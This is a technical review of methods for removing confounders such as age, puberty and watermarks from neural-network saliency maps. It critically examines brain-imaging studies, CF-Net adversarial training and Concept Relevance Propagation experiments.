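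Adeli and colleagues test the features jointly by adding a second predictor that guesses the confounder from all of them. The encoder learns to make this predictor's guesses uncorrelated with the true values. They prove that if no function of the features has any covariance with the confounder, then the confounder's average value does not depend on them. This covers curved relationships and those spread across several features, as well as linear ones. In practice, the second predictor can rule out only the functions it can learn. Someone using the masking method could train a similar predictor on the features that passed, to check whether they still predict the confounder.

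Adeli and colleagues tested their method on a variant of the four-blob images. A value σ_A controls the two blobs on one diagonal, and a confounding value σ_B controls the other two. Both range from 1 to 4 in one group and from 3 to 6 in the other. An ordinary network reached almost 95% training accuracy, while their method and two others reached almost 90%. Adeli and colleagues say that σ_A alone allows at most 90%, and conclude that the ordinary network also used σ_B.

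Their maximum accuracy for σ_A alone appears to be too high. If each image has a single σ_A, it falls in the overlap between 3 and 4 a third of the time, and guessing is then right half the time. This gives a maximum of 2/3 + 1/6, or 83.3%. *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models* (2022) gives the same figure for a test with these ranges. Using both σ_A and σ_B raises the maximum to 94.4%, which fits the result for the ordinary network. A network with 90% accuracy must still be using some information from σ_B or have memorized details of the training images.

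Some methods remove only part of a feature. *Metadata Normalization* (2021) adds a layer during training that regresses each feature on the confounder and subtracts the part the confounder explains. For a feature d + z, this would leave d. The subtraction can also remove real group differences that correlate with age, so *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models* includes the label in the regression to preserve them.

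Another approach is to remove a direction that combines many features. *AI-based association analysis for medical imaging using latent-space geometric confounder correction* (2023) trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, so that the confounder corresponds to a direction in the compressed representation. It then finds a direction related to the condition of interest and at right angles to the confounder's, and reconstructs images along it to show what changes.

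A direction represents information spread across many units better than a list of units, but it can't separate two influences that the predictor combines in the same way. In the example with 100 features, age raises all the features equally, and the score also weights them equally. Removing the age direction from the score's gradient at that layer would therefore reduce the gradient to zero.

### When the confounder overlaps the signal

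The experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows that selection and masking together can remove known regions from a saliency map. It was an easy case because the confounder occupied separate quarters of the image and most features responded to only one quarter. Covering quarters B and C in the original map would have produced a similar picture. The synthetic tests in *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias* and *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models* also put the confounder in separate parts of the image. In a brain, however, a disease and ageing may both enlarge the same fluid-filled space, so the edited map should keep only part of the signal at that location.

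Zhao and colleagues also judged the blob maps by eye. They did not score them numerically or compare the results with removing the same number of features at random. They used only one strength of confounding. *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* (2025), which tests a training method, multiplies its synthetic confounder by a factor between 0 and 1. Scaling the confounder in the same way here could show how weak it has to be before the regression misses it.

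Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Explanations Explain?* that a network trained on synthetic data may not use the intended features. They therefore keep a trained network fixed and optimize patches of an image until one patch drives a chosen output and another has almost no effect on it, whether or not the first patch is present. They then measure how much attribution goes to the ineffective patch, where lower is better. The plain gradient scored 0.835, while Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the output, scored 0.047. The edited maps of Zhao and colleagues start from the plain gradient, so some of the attribution that remains after masking may have little to do with the prediction.

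Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, come closer to the difficult case. They generated 2,002 artificial brain scans in which a disease deforms one region, the left insular cortex. The confounder is a second deformation, present in 70% of the diseased brains and 30% of the others. They made three versions of the same brains: one with the confounder next to the disease region, one with it in the opposite hemisphere, and one without it. SmoothGrad maps of the trained classifiers highlighted both the disease region and the confounded one.

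Stanley and colleagues then retrained the encoder until a second predictor could not tell which scans had the confounding deformation. Before retraining, the confounder increased the gap in true-positive rates between scans with and without it by 22 percentage points when it was next to the disease and by 17 when it was far away. Retraining reduced these figures to 12 and 5. The second predictor performed at chance in both cases, so chance performance did not prove that the confounding was gone. Stanley and colleagues suggest that the features for the disease and the confounder may have been too similar to separate. They didn't test gradient masking, but masking whole features would face the same difficulty.

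*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a test with complete overlap. The images are 8 by 8 pixels. A signal that depends on the class appears in the two left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class appears in the two top corners, so both are present at the top left. A classifier can use the top right corner to measure the distractor and subtract it from the top left. The top right corner is therefore a suppressor variable rather than a confounder, because it improves the prediction but has no relationship with the label.

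Even for nearly perfect classifiers, the gradient gave substantial scores to the top right corner. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored that corner higher than the bottom left, which contains only signal. The best maps came from methods such as the activation pattern, which measures the covariance between each pixel and the model's output. It highlighted both signal blobs and nothing in the right half of the image. Wilming and colleagues argue that a pixel should count as important only if it has a statistical relationship with the label. The gradient still correctly shows that the classifier uses the top right corner, and is misleading only when used to locate the disease.

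Another hand-worked example shows that the regression of Zhao and colleagues handles a suppressor badly. Let h₁ = d + z, h₂ = z and s = h₁ − h₂ = d. This network corrects for age perfectly, so its score contains only the disease pattern. But h₁ = s + z and h₂ = z, so β₂ is 1 for both features and the test drops them. Replacing the score with the label gives the same result. The useful edit would mask only h₂, leaving the part of the image where the disease appears.

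*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended such tests to nonlinear problems, using 64-by-64 images of Tetris-like shapes on noisy backgrounds. Smoothing the noise makes background pixels correlate with those under the shapes, so the background pixels can act as suppressors. Across 16 attribution methods and three types of classifier, popular methods often did no better than random scores or an edge detector. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for comparing attribution methods, notes that the strength of suppression is known exactly in the two-blob images but not in the *XAI-TRIS* images.

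None of these studies masks hidden features when a true confounder occupies the same pixels as the signal. Some confounders have no particular location. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) studies the direction in which the X-rays passed through the patient, front to back or back to front, which a classifier may use as a shortcut. Attribution maps for a network trained to recognize the direction showed no specific region that revealed it. The paper therefore checks for the confounder without a map, by training a small network to predict the direction from the pneumonia score alone.

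## Brain scans with age, puberty and social status removed

Zhao and colleagues applied their masking method to two sets of real brain scans, one of adults with and without HIV and one of adolescent boys and girls. In *Deep learning identifies morphological determinants of sex differences in the pre-adolescent brain* (2020), Adeli, Zhao and colleagues then used it on scans of more than 8,000 younger children. These maps are much harder to check than the maps of the four blobs, because nobody knows in advance which regions of a real brain are related to the confounder.

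### HIV and ageing

The HIV study covers 122 patients and 223 controls aged 18 to 86. The patients were 51 years old on average and the controls 45, so age is a confounder. Zhao and colleagues shrank each scan to 64 × 64 × 64 voxels and trained a network to tell the groups apart. They measured its accuracy by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the people, testing on the rest, and repeating this until everyone had been in a test group. The normalized accuracy, which adjusts for the unequal group sizes, was 73%.

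They then retrained the network on all the participants to make the maps. Its encoder produces 4,096 hidden features, and the regression test flagged 804 of them, about a fifth, as related to age. Masking these features reduced the saliency around the posterior ventricle, one of the brain's fluid-filled spaces. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this region had reflected ageing and not HIV, noting that the ventricles grow with age.

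That fact supports their conclusion less than it seems to. They also cite evidence that HIV speeds up brain ageing, in which case it may enlarge the ventricles too. The regression fits a single age slope to patients and controls together, so the posterior ventricle could fade from the map even if HIV had affected it.

### How many features chance would remove

Zhao and colleagues tested all 4,096 features for a relationship with age at the 5% level, without correcting for the number of tests. If none were related to age, about 205 would still fail the test on average, well below the 804 that did. If the test caught every age-related feature, about 630 of the 804 were related to age and about 170 were unrelated features removed by chance. If it missed some, fewer of the 804 were unrelated to age.

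These estimates are averages, and the number of false alarms in a single study could be far from them. Many features draw on overlapping parts of the same brains, so false alarms tend to occur together.

The t-test also treats each scan in the regressions as independent, as if it came from a different person. To get enough training data, Zhao and colleagues made slightly altered copies of the scans by shifting them by up to one voxel, rotating them by up to one degree and swapping left and right. This turned 345 scans into 2,048, or about six per person. The paper describes fitting the regressions to "all N training images" but doesn't specify whether these were the originals or the copies. Copies of one person's scan are not independent, because they share the same age and have similar features.

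By a rough calculation, if the six copies were identical, the test would flag 42% of clean features instead of 5%. That is about 1,700 features, twice the number it actually flagged, so either the regressions used the originals or the copies differed from one another. But by the same calculation, a correlation of only 0.26 between the features of two copies, after allowing for the score, would be enough for chance alone to produce about 804 flagged features. Running the regressions on one scan per person would remove this doubt.

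### Sex differences and puberty

The adolescent study used scans of 334 boys and 340 girls aged 12 to 21. The two groups were similar in age, but the girls were further through puberty, averaging 3.41 on a pubertal development scale against 2.86 for the boys. The network predicted sex with 89.5% normalized accuracy. After masking, saliency was mainly in the temporal lobe, in line with earlier research on adolescents. The puberty-related features had contributed mostly to saliency in frontal and inferior parietal regions. Saliency also fell at the caudate, a structure deep in the brain.

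Earlier studies often found that the caudate was proportionately larger in female participants across different ages, so its fading from the map doesn't obviously fit the literature. Zhao and colleagues suggest that puberty may contribute to this difference. They may be right, but this shows that comparison with earlier anatomical findings is a weak test of the map, because they count agreement as support, as with the temporal lobe and the ventricle, and treat disagreement as a possible discovery.

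Adeli and colleagues studied 8,144 children aged 9 and 10 from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study in the United States. Their network predicted the sex of held-out children with 89.6% accuracy, or 87.3% in a subset matched for head size. The girls averaged 2.0 on the puberty scale and the boys 1.3. The researchers masked every feature related to puberty, age or socioeconomic status (estimated from the parents' education).

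Of the three confounders, age and socioeconomic status hardly needed removing. The average ages of the boys and girls differed by about 11 days. Socioeconomic status did not differ significantly between them, so it does not fit Adeli and colleagues' definition of a confounder, which requires a significant difference. A variable unrelated to sex cannot create a false link between the brain and sex, so masking features related to that variable mostly discards information.

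Adeli and colleagues left the 5% threshold uncorrected so that the test would catch as many confounded features as possible. With three confounders, about 14% of unconfounded features would fail by chance if the tests were independent. With 8,144 scans, the test can also flag a feature when a confounder explains as little as 0.05% of its remaining variance. Adeli and colleagues don't give the number of features removed in their results section, so we can't tell from it how much of the network the cleaned map still covers.

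The original map highlighted parts of the temporal lobes, the cerebellum, regions below the cortex and the white matter near them. The cleaned map was more concentrated, and its ten most relevant regions included the hippocampus, amygdala, insula, putamen and four parts of the cerebellum. The cerebellum was also the region most affected by puberty, according to a separate map of the removed features. It can appear in both maps if some features that respond to it are related to puberty and others aren't.

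The original and cleaned maps are difficult to compare, however, because Adeli and colleagues scaled each map separately. They warn that the values have meaning only within one map. Suppose that masking lowers the saliency of one region from 10 to 5 and leaves another at 4. Dividing each map by its largest value would raise the second region from 0.4 to 0.8, even though its unscaled saliency stayed the same.

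Adeli and colleagues also compared the volumes of the ten regions between boys and girls. They found no significant difference in four of them: the insula, the amygdala and two parts of the cerebellum. They suggest that the network can detect differences in structure that volume measurements miss. But a region can also appear in a saliency map without mattering much to the prediction, and comparing volumes cannot show which explanation is correct.

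### What the studies left untested

The researchers tested their classifiers on held-out people, but drew the maps from networks retrained on everyone. Neither paper reports an ablation or a comparison with masking the same number of features at random, or whether a second training run gives a similar cleaned map. Adeli and colleagues repeated their cross-validation five times and found that accuracy varied by only about 0.13 percentage points, but networks with the same accuracy can rely on different features.

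The classifier's predictions provide useful evidence, independent of the saliency map, about how much it depends on puberty. The boys it misclassified were further through puberty than the other boys, and the misclassified girls were less far through it than the other girls. Yet among children at the same pubertal stage, accuracy was still between 88.9% and 90.1%, so the classifier can predict sex without relying on differences in puberty between boys and girls.

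*Decoupling Disease, Covariates, and Individual Variability* (2026) trains networks to separate signs of disease from other variation. It tests its saliency maps directly by masking the highest-scoring regions in test-set scans, and reports that the predicted probability of disease falls more rapidly. Running a similar test of a cleaned map on the refactored network could show that the map matches that network, but not that the researchers removed the right features. The HIV study doesn't report whether the 3,292 remaining features still predict age.

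*Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) reviews 75 studies and describes the HIV study's method as a modification of the plain gradient. It repeats the study's conclusion that the posterior ventricle reflected age more than HIV. The review describes deletion tests elsewhere but doesn't mention that the HIV study lacks one.

### Removing the confounder during training

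Cleaning a map leaves the classifier as it was. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, tried to change the classifier itself. Their network, CF-Net, adds a second predictor for the confounder, as in *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias*. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The encoder and the first predictor learn to predict the label from all the training scans.
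2. With the encoder frozen, the second predictor learns to make estimates that correlate with the confounder.
3. With the second predictor frozen, the encoder adjusts its features to reduce that correlation.

If L is the error in predicting the label, c the confounder and ĉ the estimate of it, the three steps together aim for

min (encoder, predictor) max (second predictor) of L + λ · corr²(c, ĉ)

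Zhao, Adeli and Pohl set λ, the weight given to the confounder, to 1. In the HIV experiment, steps 2 and 3 use only the controls, so the network can still use any ageing caused by HIV. The 2019 regressions did not make this distinction.

Zhao, Adeli and Pohl tested CF-Net on the same two sets of scans as the 2019 study and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in the two groups. They also chose subsets in which the groups matched on the confounder. They split by puberty at a score of 3.2 and by age at 50.4 years.

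| Balanced accuracy (%) | Ordinary network | CF-Net |
|---|---|---|
| HIV, everyone | 71.6 | 74.1 |
| HIV, matched for age | 68.4 | 74.2 |
| HIV, younger people in the matched subset | 59.7 | 69.0 |
| HIV, older people in the matched subset | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| Sex, everyone | 90.3 | 88.8 |
| Sex, matched for puberty | 87.3 | 88.5 |
| Sex, earlier puberty | 79.5 | 87.8 |
| Sex, later puberty | 90.6 | 93.0 |

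The ordinary network detected only 36% of the younger HIV patients in the matched subset, because most of the young people in its training data were healthy. CF-Net detected 63%. Masking age-related features in a saliency map could not have raised the ordinary network's detection rate.

The evidence for better accuracy is modest. Three of the eight comparisons in the table are significant on their own, with p-values between 0.035 and 0.045, but none would remain significant after a standard correction for eight tests. The results for sex also depend on which participants are used in steps 2 and 3. The figures in the table come from using only boys. Using only girls gave 84.3% on the matched subset and using everyone gave 83.3%, both worse than the ordinary network. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl say they used boys because the boys covered the full range of puberty scores, while few girls had low ones,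 but they acknowledge that in theory either group would have been suitable.

The evidence that CF-Net removed age from its features is stronger. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl trained a new predictor to estimate the controls' ages from the hidden features. On held-out people, the estimates correlated with true age at 0.95 using the ordinary network's features, but only at 0.12, which was not significant, using CF-Net's. The ordinary network has much the same design as the 2019 network and learned from the same scans, so the 2019 features probably contained almost as much information about age. It is unknown whether masking 804 of them removed most of that information.

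A third experiment used hand X-rays of 12,611 children to estimate their bone age, with sex as the confounder because the boys were older on average. CF-Net reduced the average error from 13.8 months to 11.2. Since age is continuous, there was no single group to use for steps 2 and 3, so the researchers sampled equal numbers of boys and girls with matching ages between 75 and 175 months. Without this restriction, CF-Net did about as well as the ordinary network.

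### Different networks, different maps

Zhao, Adeli and Pohl also made saliency maps, this time from held-out scans. In the HIV experiment, the ordinary network relied on areas near the ventricles and on the cerebellum, while CF-Net used neither. The ventricle result matches the 2019 cleaned map, but both studies used the same scans, so it is not an independent replication.

CF-Net also relied more on the precentral and postcentral gyri, two strips of cortex that are involved in movement and touch and that other researchers have linked to HIV. During training, the network can learn new features to replace those it loses, whereas a cleaned map can only show features that the original network had.

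The two approaches produce different results for the adolescents. The 2019 cleaned map showed sex differences mainly in the temporal lobe and less saliency at the caudate. CF-Net's map highlighted only subcortical regions, the part of the brain that contains the caudate. Both maps could be accurate, since they describe different networks, but someone who wanted to know where boys' and girls' brains differ after allowing for puberty would get a different answer from each.

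Findings on the younger children conflict in a similar way. *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* trained networks on 10,686 ABCD scans, with added layers to subtract the part of the features that puberty explains. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to 85.1%, and the network stopped using the cerebellum. The paper presents this as a success, citing Adeli and colleagues' finding that puberty affects the cerebellum most. However, four parts of the cerebellum were among the top ten regions in the 2020 cleaned map. That map may have kept some of the effect of puberty, the later training may have removed a real sex difference, or the new network may have found enough information in other regions.

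Masking has some practical advantages over adversarial training, in which one part of a network learns to defeat another, as in CF-Net. The regression test can handle several confounders at once, although Zhao, Adeli and Pohl tested only one at a time, whereas *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* reports that adversarial training scales poorly to more than one. Masking the kept features also gives a map of the confounder's influence, as Adeli and colleagues showed for puberty, which CF-Net cannot provide directly. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl think no method can guarantee to separate the effects using the data alone if the two groups don't overlap on the confounder at all, for example because every patient is older than every control.

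### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent uses of masked saliency maps on brain scans are hard to find, and researchers more often control for confounders in other ways. *Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real‐world dataset* (2025) uses adversarial training to keep age, sex, scanning site and scan type out of its image features, then gives the classifier age and sex as separate inputs. *Deep learning‐based MRI analysis reveals Lewy body co‐pathology accelerates brain aging* (2026) uses ordinary gradient maps from a model that estimates brain age and compares each patient group's average map with that of cognitively healthy people. It presents the differences as hypotheses to investigate rather than direct evidence of tissue loss.

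*Artemis* (2026) adjusts the features of each brain region for demographic variables inside the network, then computes Integrated Gradients. In its Alzheimer's experiment, the hippocampus and amygdala ranked between 54th and 88th. According to the paper, they ranked low because the demographic adjustment had already accounted for their variation. But every gradient-based study of Alzheimer's in the review by Munroe and colleagues identified the hippocampus or the medial temporal lobe around it as important. Older people are more likely to have Alzheimer's, so adjusting for age may have removed part of the disease's effect.

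Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, raise a more basic objection to methods that remove the correlation between predictions and a confounder. They argue that a network trained without the confounder as an input attributes some of the confounder's effect on the outcome to the image, and that removing the correlation afterwards doesn't correct this.

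For example, suppose an outcome is y = x + z, where x is a brain measurement and z is a confounder. Both x and z have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. A model given only x will predict 1.5x, because x partly predicts z. Subtracting the part of this prediction that z explains leaves 1.5(x − 0.5z). The result is uncorrelated with z, but the weight on x is still 1.5 when it should be 1.

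Pfeuffer and colleagues show that adversarial training can also give biased results when the confounder affects the outcome partly by changing the brain. Their proof covers methods that remove the dependence across everyone, so it doesn't apply exactly to CF-Net, which removes it within one group. Masking has a related problem, because the features it keeps still have their weights from training, when the model didn't include the confounder.

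They instead refit the network's last layer with the confounder as a separate term, using different people to train the encoder and the last layer. They tested this on brain scans after deliberately introducing confounding, and the refitted model performed almost as well as one trained on unconfounded data.

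## A watermark in photographs: masking relevance by channel

A watermark is easier to study than age, because anyone can see where it is in a photograph. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues found one in a photograph of a safe while demonstrating Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022). CRP restricts layer-wise relevance propagation to chosen channels, mainly to show what each channel contributes to a prediction. Users can also remove a channel by selecting all the others.

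### The selection term

CRP adds one factor to the basic relevance rule, which sets the share that unit j passes down to unit i:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · bⱼ · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the input from i to j, zⱼ is j's total input, and bⱼ is 1 if the user has selected unit j and 0 otherwise. Achtibat and colleagues write bⱼ as the sum Σ δⱼc over the selected units c, where δⱼc is 1 if j and c are the same unit and 0 otherwise. In layers where the user selects nothing, every unit passes its relevance on.

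CRP gives every unit in a convolutional channel the same mask value b. As in partial back-propagation, it multiplies the relevance at the chosen layer by the mask and propagates the result down to the pixels, so one backward pass produces one edited map.

Ordinary relevance maps already take this step at the output, where the method discards the scores of all classes but one. CRP also does this in hidden layers. For example, a user might select "dog" at the output and a hidden-layer channel that responds to fur.

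Selecting several channels in one layer works like a logical OR, because relevance can pass through any of them, while selecting channels in different layers works like AND, because relevance must pass through a selected channel in each layer. This matters when removing channels from two layers. Suppose the score is 10, of which 4 passes through both channel A and channel B in a lower layer, 2 through A alone, 3 through B alone and 1 through neither. Masking both channels leaves 1. Subtracting A's map (total 6) and B's map (total 7) from the full map would leave −3, because the 4 that passes through both would be subtracted twice.

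### Kept and removed parts add up

Every share is proportional to the relevance above it, so the map for two channels together is the sum of their separate maps. It follows that the map of the kept channels and the map of the removed ones add up to the full map. The two-pixel network from the first section, with a score of 12, gives:

| Selected features | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
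| h₁ | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| h₂ | −4 | 1 | −3 |
| Both | 2 | 10 | 12 |

Removing h₂ leaves the first row. Each row sums to the relevance of its feature, as long as no biases or stabilizing terms absorb relevance on the way to the input.

A channel with less total relevance can look brighter in the map than one with more. In a photograph of a dog, Achtibat and colleagues found that the fur channel contributed more relevance to the prediction than the eye channel. But the eye channel's relevance was concentrated on a few pixels, while the fur channel's was spread over many, so the eye stood out in the full map. Removing the eye channel could therefore change the map more than removing the fur channel.

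### When the result is a masked gradient

In a ReLU network, the basic relevance rule gives gradient times input, as Shrikumar and colleagues proved. With CRP's mask, it gives the masked gradient times the input. To see why, suppose that the relevance of each unit j in a layer is its activation times the score's gradient, aⱼ · ∂s/∂aⱼ. This is true at the output, where the relevance is the score itself. With zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, the unit i below then receives

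Rᵢ = aᵢ · Σⱼ bⱼ · wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ / zⱼ) · ∂s/∂aⱼ

For a ReLU unit, the ratio aⱼ/zⱼ is 1 when the input is positive and 0 when it is negative, the same as the ReLU's derivative. The sum is therefore the chain rule with a mask, and the same step repeats down to the pixels. In the example, the masked gradient was (3, 9) and the input was (2, 1), which gives the first row of the table.

The derivation requires zⱼ to include the unit's bias, and it fails if the rule adds a stabilizing ε. It also fails for other activation functions. A tanh unit with an input of 2 has an output of 0.96, so the ratio of output to input is 0.48, but the derivative is 0.07. The predictors that Zhao and colleagues used for brain scans contain tanh units, so masking relevance and masking the gradient would give noticeably different maps for them.

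Achtibat and colleagues mostly combine several relevance rules in one network, including a rule that counts only positive contributions. With these combinations, the kept and removed maps still add up to the full map, but they are no longer gradients times inputs. Some rules of this kind also give maps that barely depend on the upper layers.

### The photograph of a safe

The watermark experiment used VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet. For a photograph of a safe, the relevance map highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark. Achtibat and colleagues added up each channel's relevance within that band and found that channels 203, 361, 483, 454, 414 and 486 of one layer contributed most.

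Achtibat and colleagues then had to find out what these filters respond to. The usual approach is to collect the images that activate a filter most strongly, and those images suggested that the filters respond to white strokes. They prefer to collect the images in which the filter carries the most relevance, because a filter can respond strongly to something that has no effect on the prediction. These images suggested that the filters have a narrower use, detecting white strokes in written characters.

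To test whether the prediction depended on the watermark, they set the 20 filters with the most relevance in the band to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its top four classes. The filters contributed to the prediction of "safe" but did not determine it.

Achtibat and colleagues conclude that the network also works properly on safes without a watermark. One photograph is weak evidence for this, and other filters may still have detected the lettering after these 20 were masked. Painting over the watermark, or using photographs of safes that never had one, would test this more directly.

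Achtibat and colleagues found a stronger dependence in a network that classifies skin lesions. Many of its training photographs contained colourful plasters, and filter 248 of a late layer responded to them. They took the hidden values at the position of a plaster in one image and gradually blended them into 160 images without plasters. On average, the score for one diagnosis rose and the score for another fell, which in some cases changed the prediction. Replacing the plaster's values with those of bare skin in 25 other images lowered the score for the first diagnosis. This is a form of activation patching, and it is better evidence than the deletion test on the safe because it shows the effect of both adding and removing the plaster's values.

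### A filter with several uses

The network used the same watermark shortcut for several classes besides safes. Achtibat and colleagues searched for other images in which filter 361 carried a lot of relevance and found similar lettering in photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. Some of the watermarks were hard to see.

The network also used filter 361 to recognize a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Deleting the filter could damage predictions that use it legitimately, so the researchers suggest correcting the network for particular classes instead. Masking the filter in an attribution map has the same problem, because it removes part of the watermark's influence in a photograph of a safe but removes the whiskers in a photograph of a puma. Anyone who chooses channels once for a whole dataset, as Zhao and colleagues did for the confounders in brain scans, will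 have this problem.

A mask could instead set the filter's relevance to zero only at the positions under the watermark, since each position has its own unit. But a unit in a deep layer depends on a large patch of the image, so this separates the filter's two uses only if they occur far enough apart in the image.

Channels that respond to the same thing can also have opposite effects. In another layer, Achtibat and colleagues found four filters that all responded to buttons or keys. For the class "remote control", the two filters for round buttons had positive relevance and a filter for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop computer", the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth filter responded to the buttons in both classes but had little or no relevance to either, and mattered mainly for typewriter keyboards. Masking all four as a single "button" feature would remove evidence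 both for and against the class, so the total might hardly change.

### Masking a direction

If a channel has several uses, or several channels share a use, removing a combination of channels may work better than removing a single one. Achtibat and colleagues say that CRP can also apply to sets of filters and to subspaces, which are sets of directions in a layer. They cite *Disentangled explanations of neural network predictions by finding relevant subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) on the subject, but their own experiments mask channels.

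The calculation is a small extension of the one for channels. Let g be the score's gradient at the hidden layer and u a direction of length one. Masking u replaces g with g − (u · g)u, which has no component along u, and back-propagation continues from there. In the two-pixel network, the features are (5, 3) and the gradient at that layer is (3, −1). If u is the direction in which both features rise equally, the gradient after masking is (2, −2). Continuing to the pixels and multiplying by the input gives:

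| Part of the map | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed: the two features rising together | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Kept: the difference between them | −4 | 8 | 4 |
| Full map | 2 | 10 | 12 |

The two parts still add up, but the kept part looks nothing like the map without h₂, which was (6, 9).

This calculation keeps everything at right angles to u. Directions that stand for concepts are often not at right angles, and then the map depends on the other directions as well as the one being removed. Suppose we remove the direction (1, 0), in which only h₁ changes. If the other direction is (0, 1), h₁ stays fixed while h₂ changes, and the kept gradient for the pixels is (−2, 1). If the other direction is (1, 1), the difference h₁ − h₂ stays fixed instead, and the kept gradient is (4, −2), with both signs reversed. Channels avoid this ambiguity because the network already fixes the full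 list of them.

### Testing the channel totals

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether a channel's total relevance predicts the effect of deleting it. They used a late layer of VGG-16 with 512 filters and 250 images that the network classified with a probability above 50%. For each image, they set filters to zero in order of relevance, starting with the highest. On average, deleting the top 16 reduced the network's confidence by 90%. When they started with the lowest instead, the network stayed confident until only a few filters remained, partly because this order removed the filters with negative relevance first.

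The ranking therefore works well, at least when deletion means setting a filter to zero. The amounts of relevance are less reliable. Seventy-four filters accounted for 90% of the relevance, but deleting only 16 removed 90% of the confidence, so a filter with 5% of the relevance won't necessarily account for 5% of the prediction.

The choice of layer also matters in a network with skip connections. In ResNet34, another image classifier, one layer carried about 52% of the relevance on average, while another carried 0.6% because most of the relevance bypassed it. Setting every channel to zero in the layer that carried 0.6% left the average confidence above 80%. Masking a watermark channel in that layer would remove almost nothing from the map, even if the watermark strongly affected the prediction through another path.

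These tests concern the total for each channel. They don't show that CRP distributes that total over the right pixels, which would require a test on the refactored network.

### The user study

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether CRP helps people detect a shortcut. They trained one VGG-16 network on images in which a black border appeared only with certain classes, so the border was a useful clue. They trained a second on images that all had the border, which made it uninformative. Cropping the border out of test images lowered the first network's score for the class by 31.2% on average and the second network's by 0.3%.

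The researchers recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and assigned 25 to each of five explanation methods. Each participant saw explanations for 14 images, seven from each network, and said whether the border had affected each prediction. In the table, the true positive rate is the share of correct answers for the first network, and the true negative rate is the share for the second. Grad-CAM produces coarse maps from a late convolutional layer, and SHAP scores parts of an image by removing them in many combinations.

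| Method | True positive rate (%) | True negative rate (%) | Accuracy (%) | Clarity rating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1 | 72.6 | 80.9 | 64.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9 | 52.6 | 63.7 | 64.9 |
| SHAP | – | – | 58.3 | 67.7 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | – | – | 56.6 | 71.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7 | 49.7 | 51.7 | 70.7 |

CRP gave by far the best results, and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. Participants' impressions did not match these results. They rated CRP the least clear of the five methods, which Achtibat and colleagues think may be due to how much information it shows. Those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident, at 77.0%, although half of their answers were wrong.

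The most informative comparison is between CRP and ordinary relevance propagation, because CRP is built on it. But besides separate maps for the four most relevant channels, the CRP group also saw example images and a short text label for each channel. A program generated the labels, and the researchers edited some of them. A label that mentioned a border or a frame would have nearly given away the answer. The study therefore supports the whole display but can't show how much the masking contributed. A further group that saw the example images and labels without the maps would have helped to separate their effects.

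Participants were also told which artifact to look for, so the study doesn't show that CRP would help them discover an unknown one. Even then, they wrongly blamed the border for 27.4% of the predictions by the network that didn't use it.

A smaller concern is that the reported p-values, below 0.0008 for the differences in accuracy, may be too low. Achtibat and colleagues say they chose 25 participants per group so that the differences would become significant. The p-values are sound if they calculated that number in advance, but not if they added participants until the differences became significant. Even then, a gap of 17 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

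The researchers knew the right answer for each network, so the study measured more than whether explanations look convincing. But it did not test faithfulness, because people can reach a correct conclusion about the border from a label or an example image even if the map beside it is wrong, and even a perfectly accurate map can be too complicated for them to use.

### Context in segmentation and object detection

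An ordinary attribution map is often uninformative for a network that outlines objects, because it tends to resemble the outline. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) adapted CRP to such networks. In one example, a network outlined a horse at a showjumping event. One channel that contributed to the outline responded to vertical bars, and its map highlighted the hurdle.

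The mask is the same as before, and only the starting point changes. A detector draws boxes around objects, so relevance starts from the class score of one box. A segmentation network scores every pixel, so Dreyer and colleagues start with a relevance of 1 at each pixel that the network assigns to the class and 0 elsewhere. This gives the assigned pixels equal weight, however confident the network is about each one. Before any losses to biases, the map therefore sums to the number of assigned pixels instead of a score. Users can also start from only some of these pixels, such as those on the wheels of a bus.

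Dreyer and colleagues tested the channel totals in two ways. In one test they deleted the most relevant channels first, and in the other they set every channel to zero and restored the most relevant first. They measured the change in a box's class score or in the average score over an outline. They report that relevance works better than activation for choosing channels, especially when an image contains several objects. Activation doesn't depend on which object is being explained, so in the picture of the horse, the strongest activations might come from the rider.

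They also used the true outline or box of each object to compute a context score for each channel, which indicates how much the network uses the channel for the background instead of the object. They used the scores to look for biases, then checked those biases by intervening on the network. Someone editing an attribution map can use the score to choose which channels to mask without needing a measured confounder.

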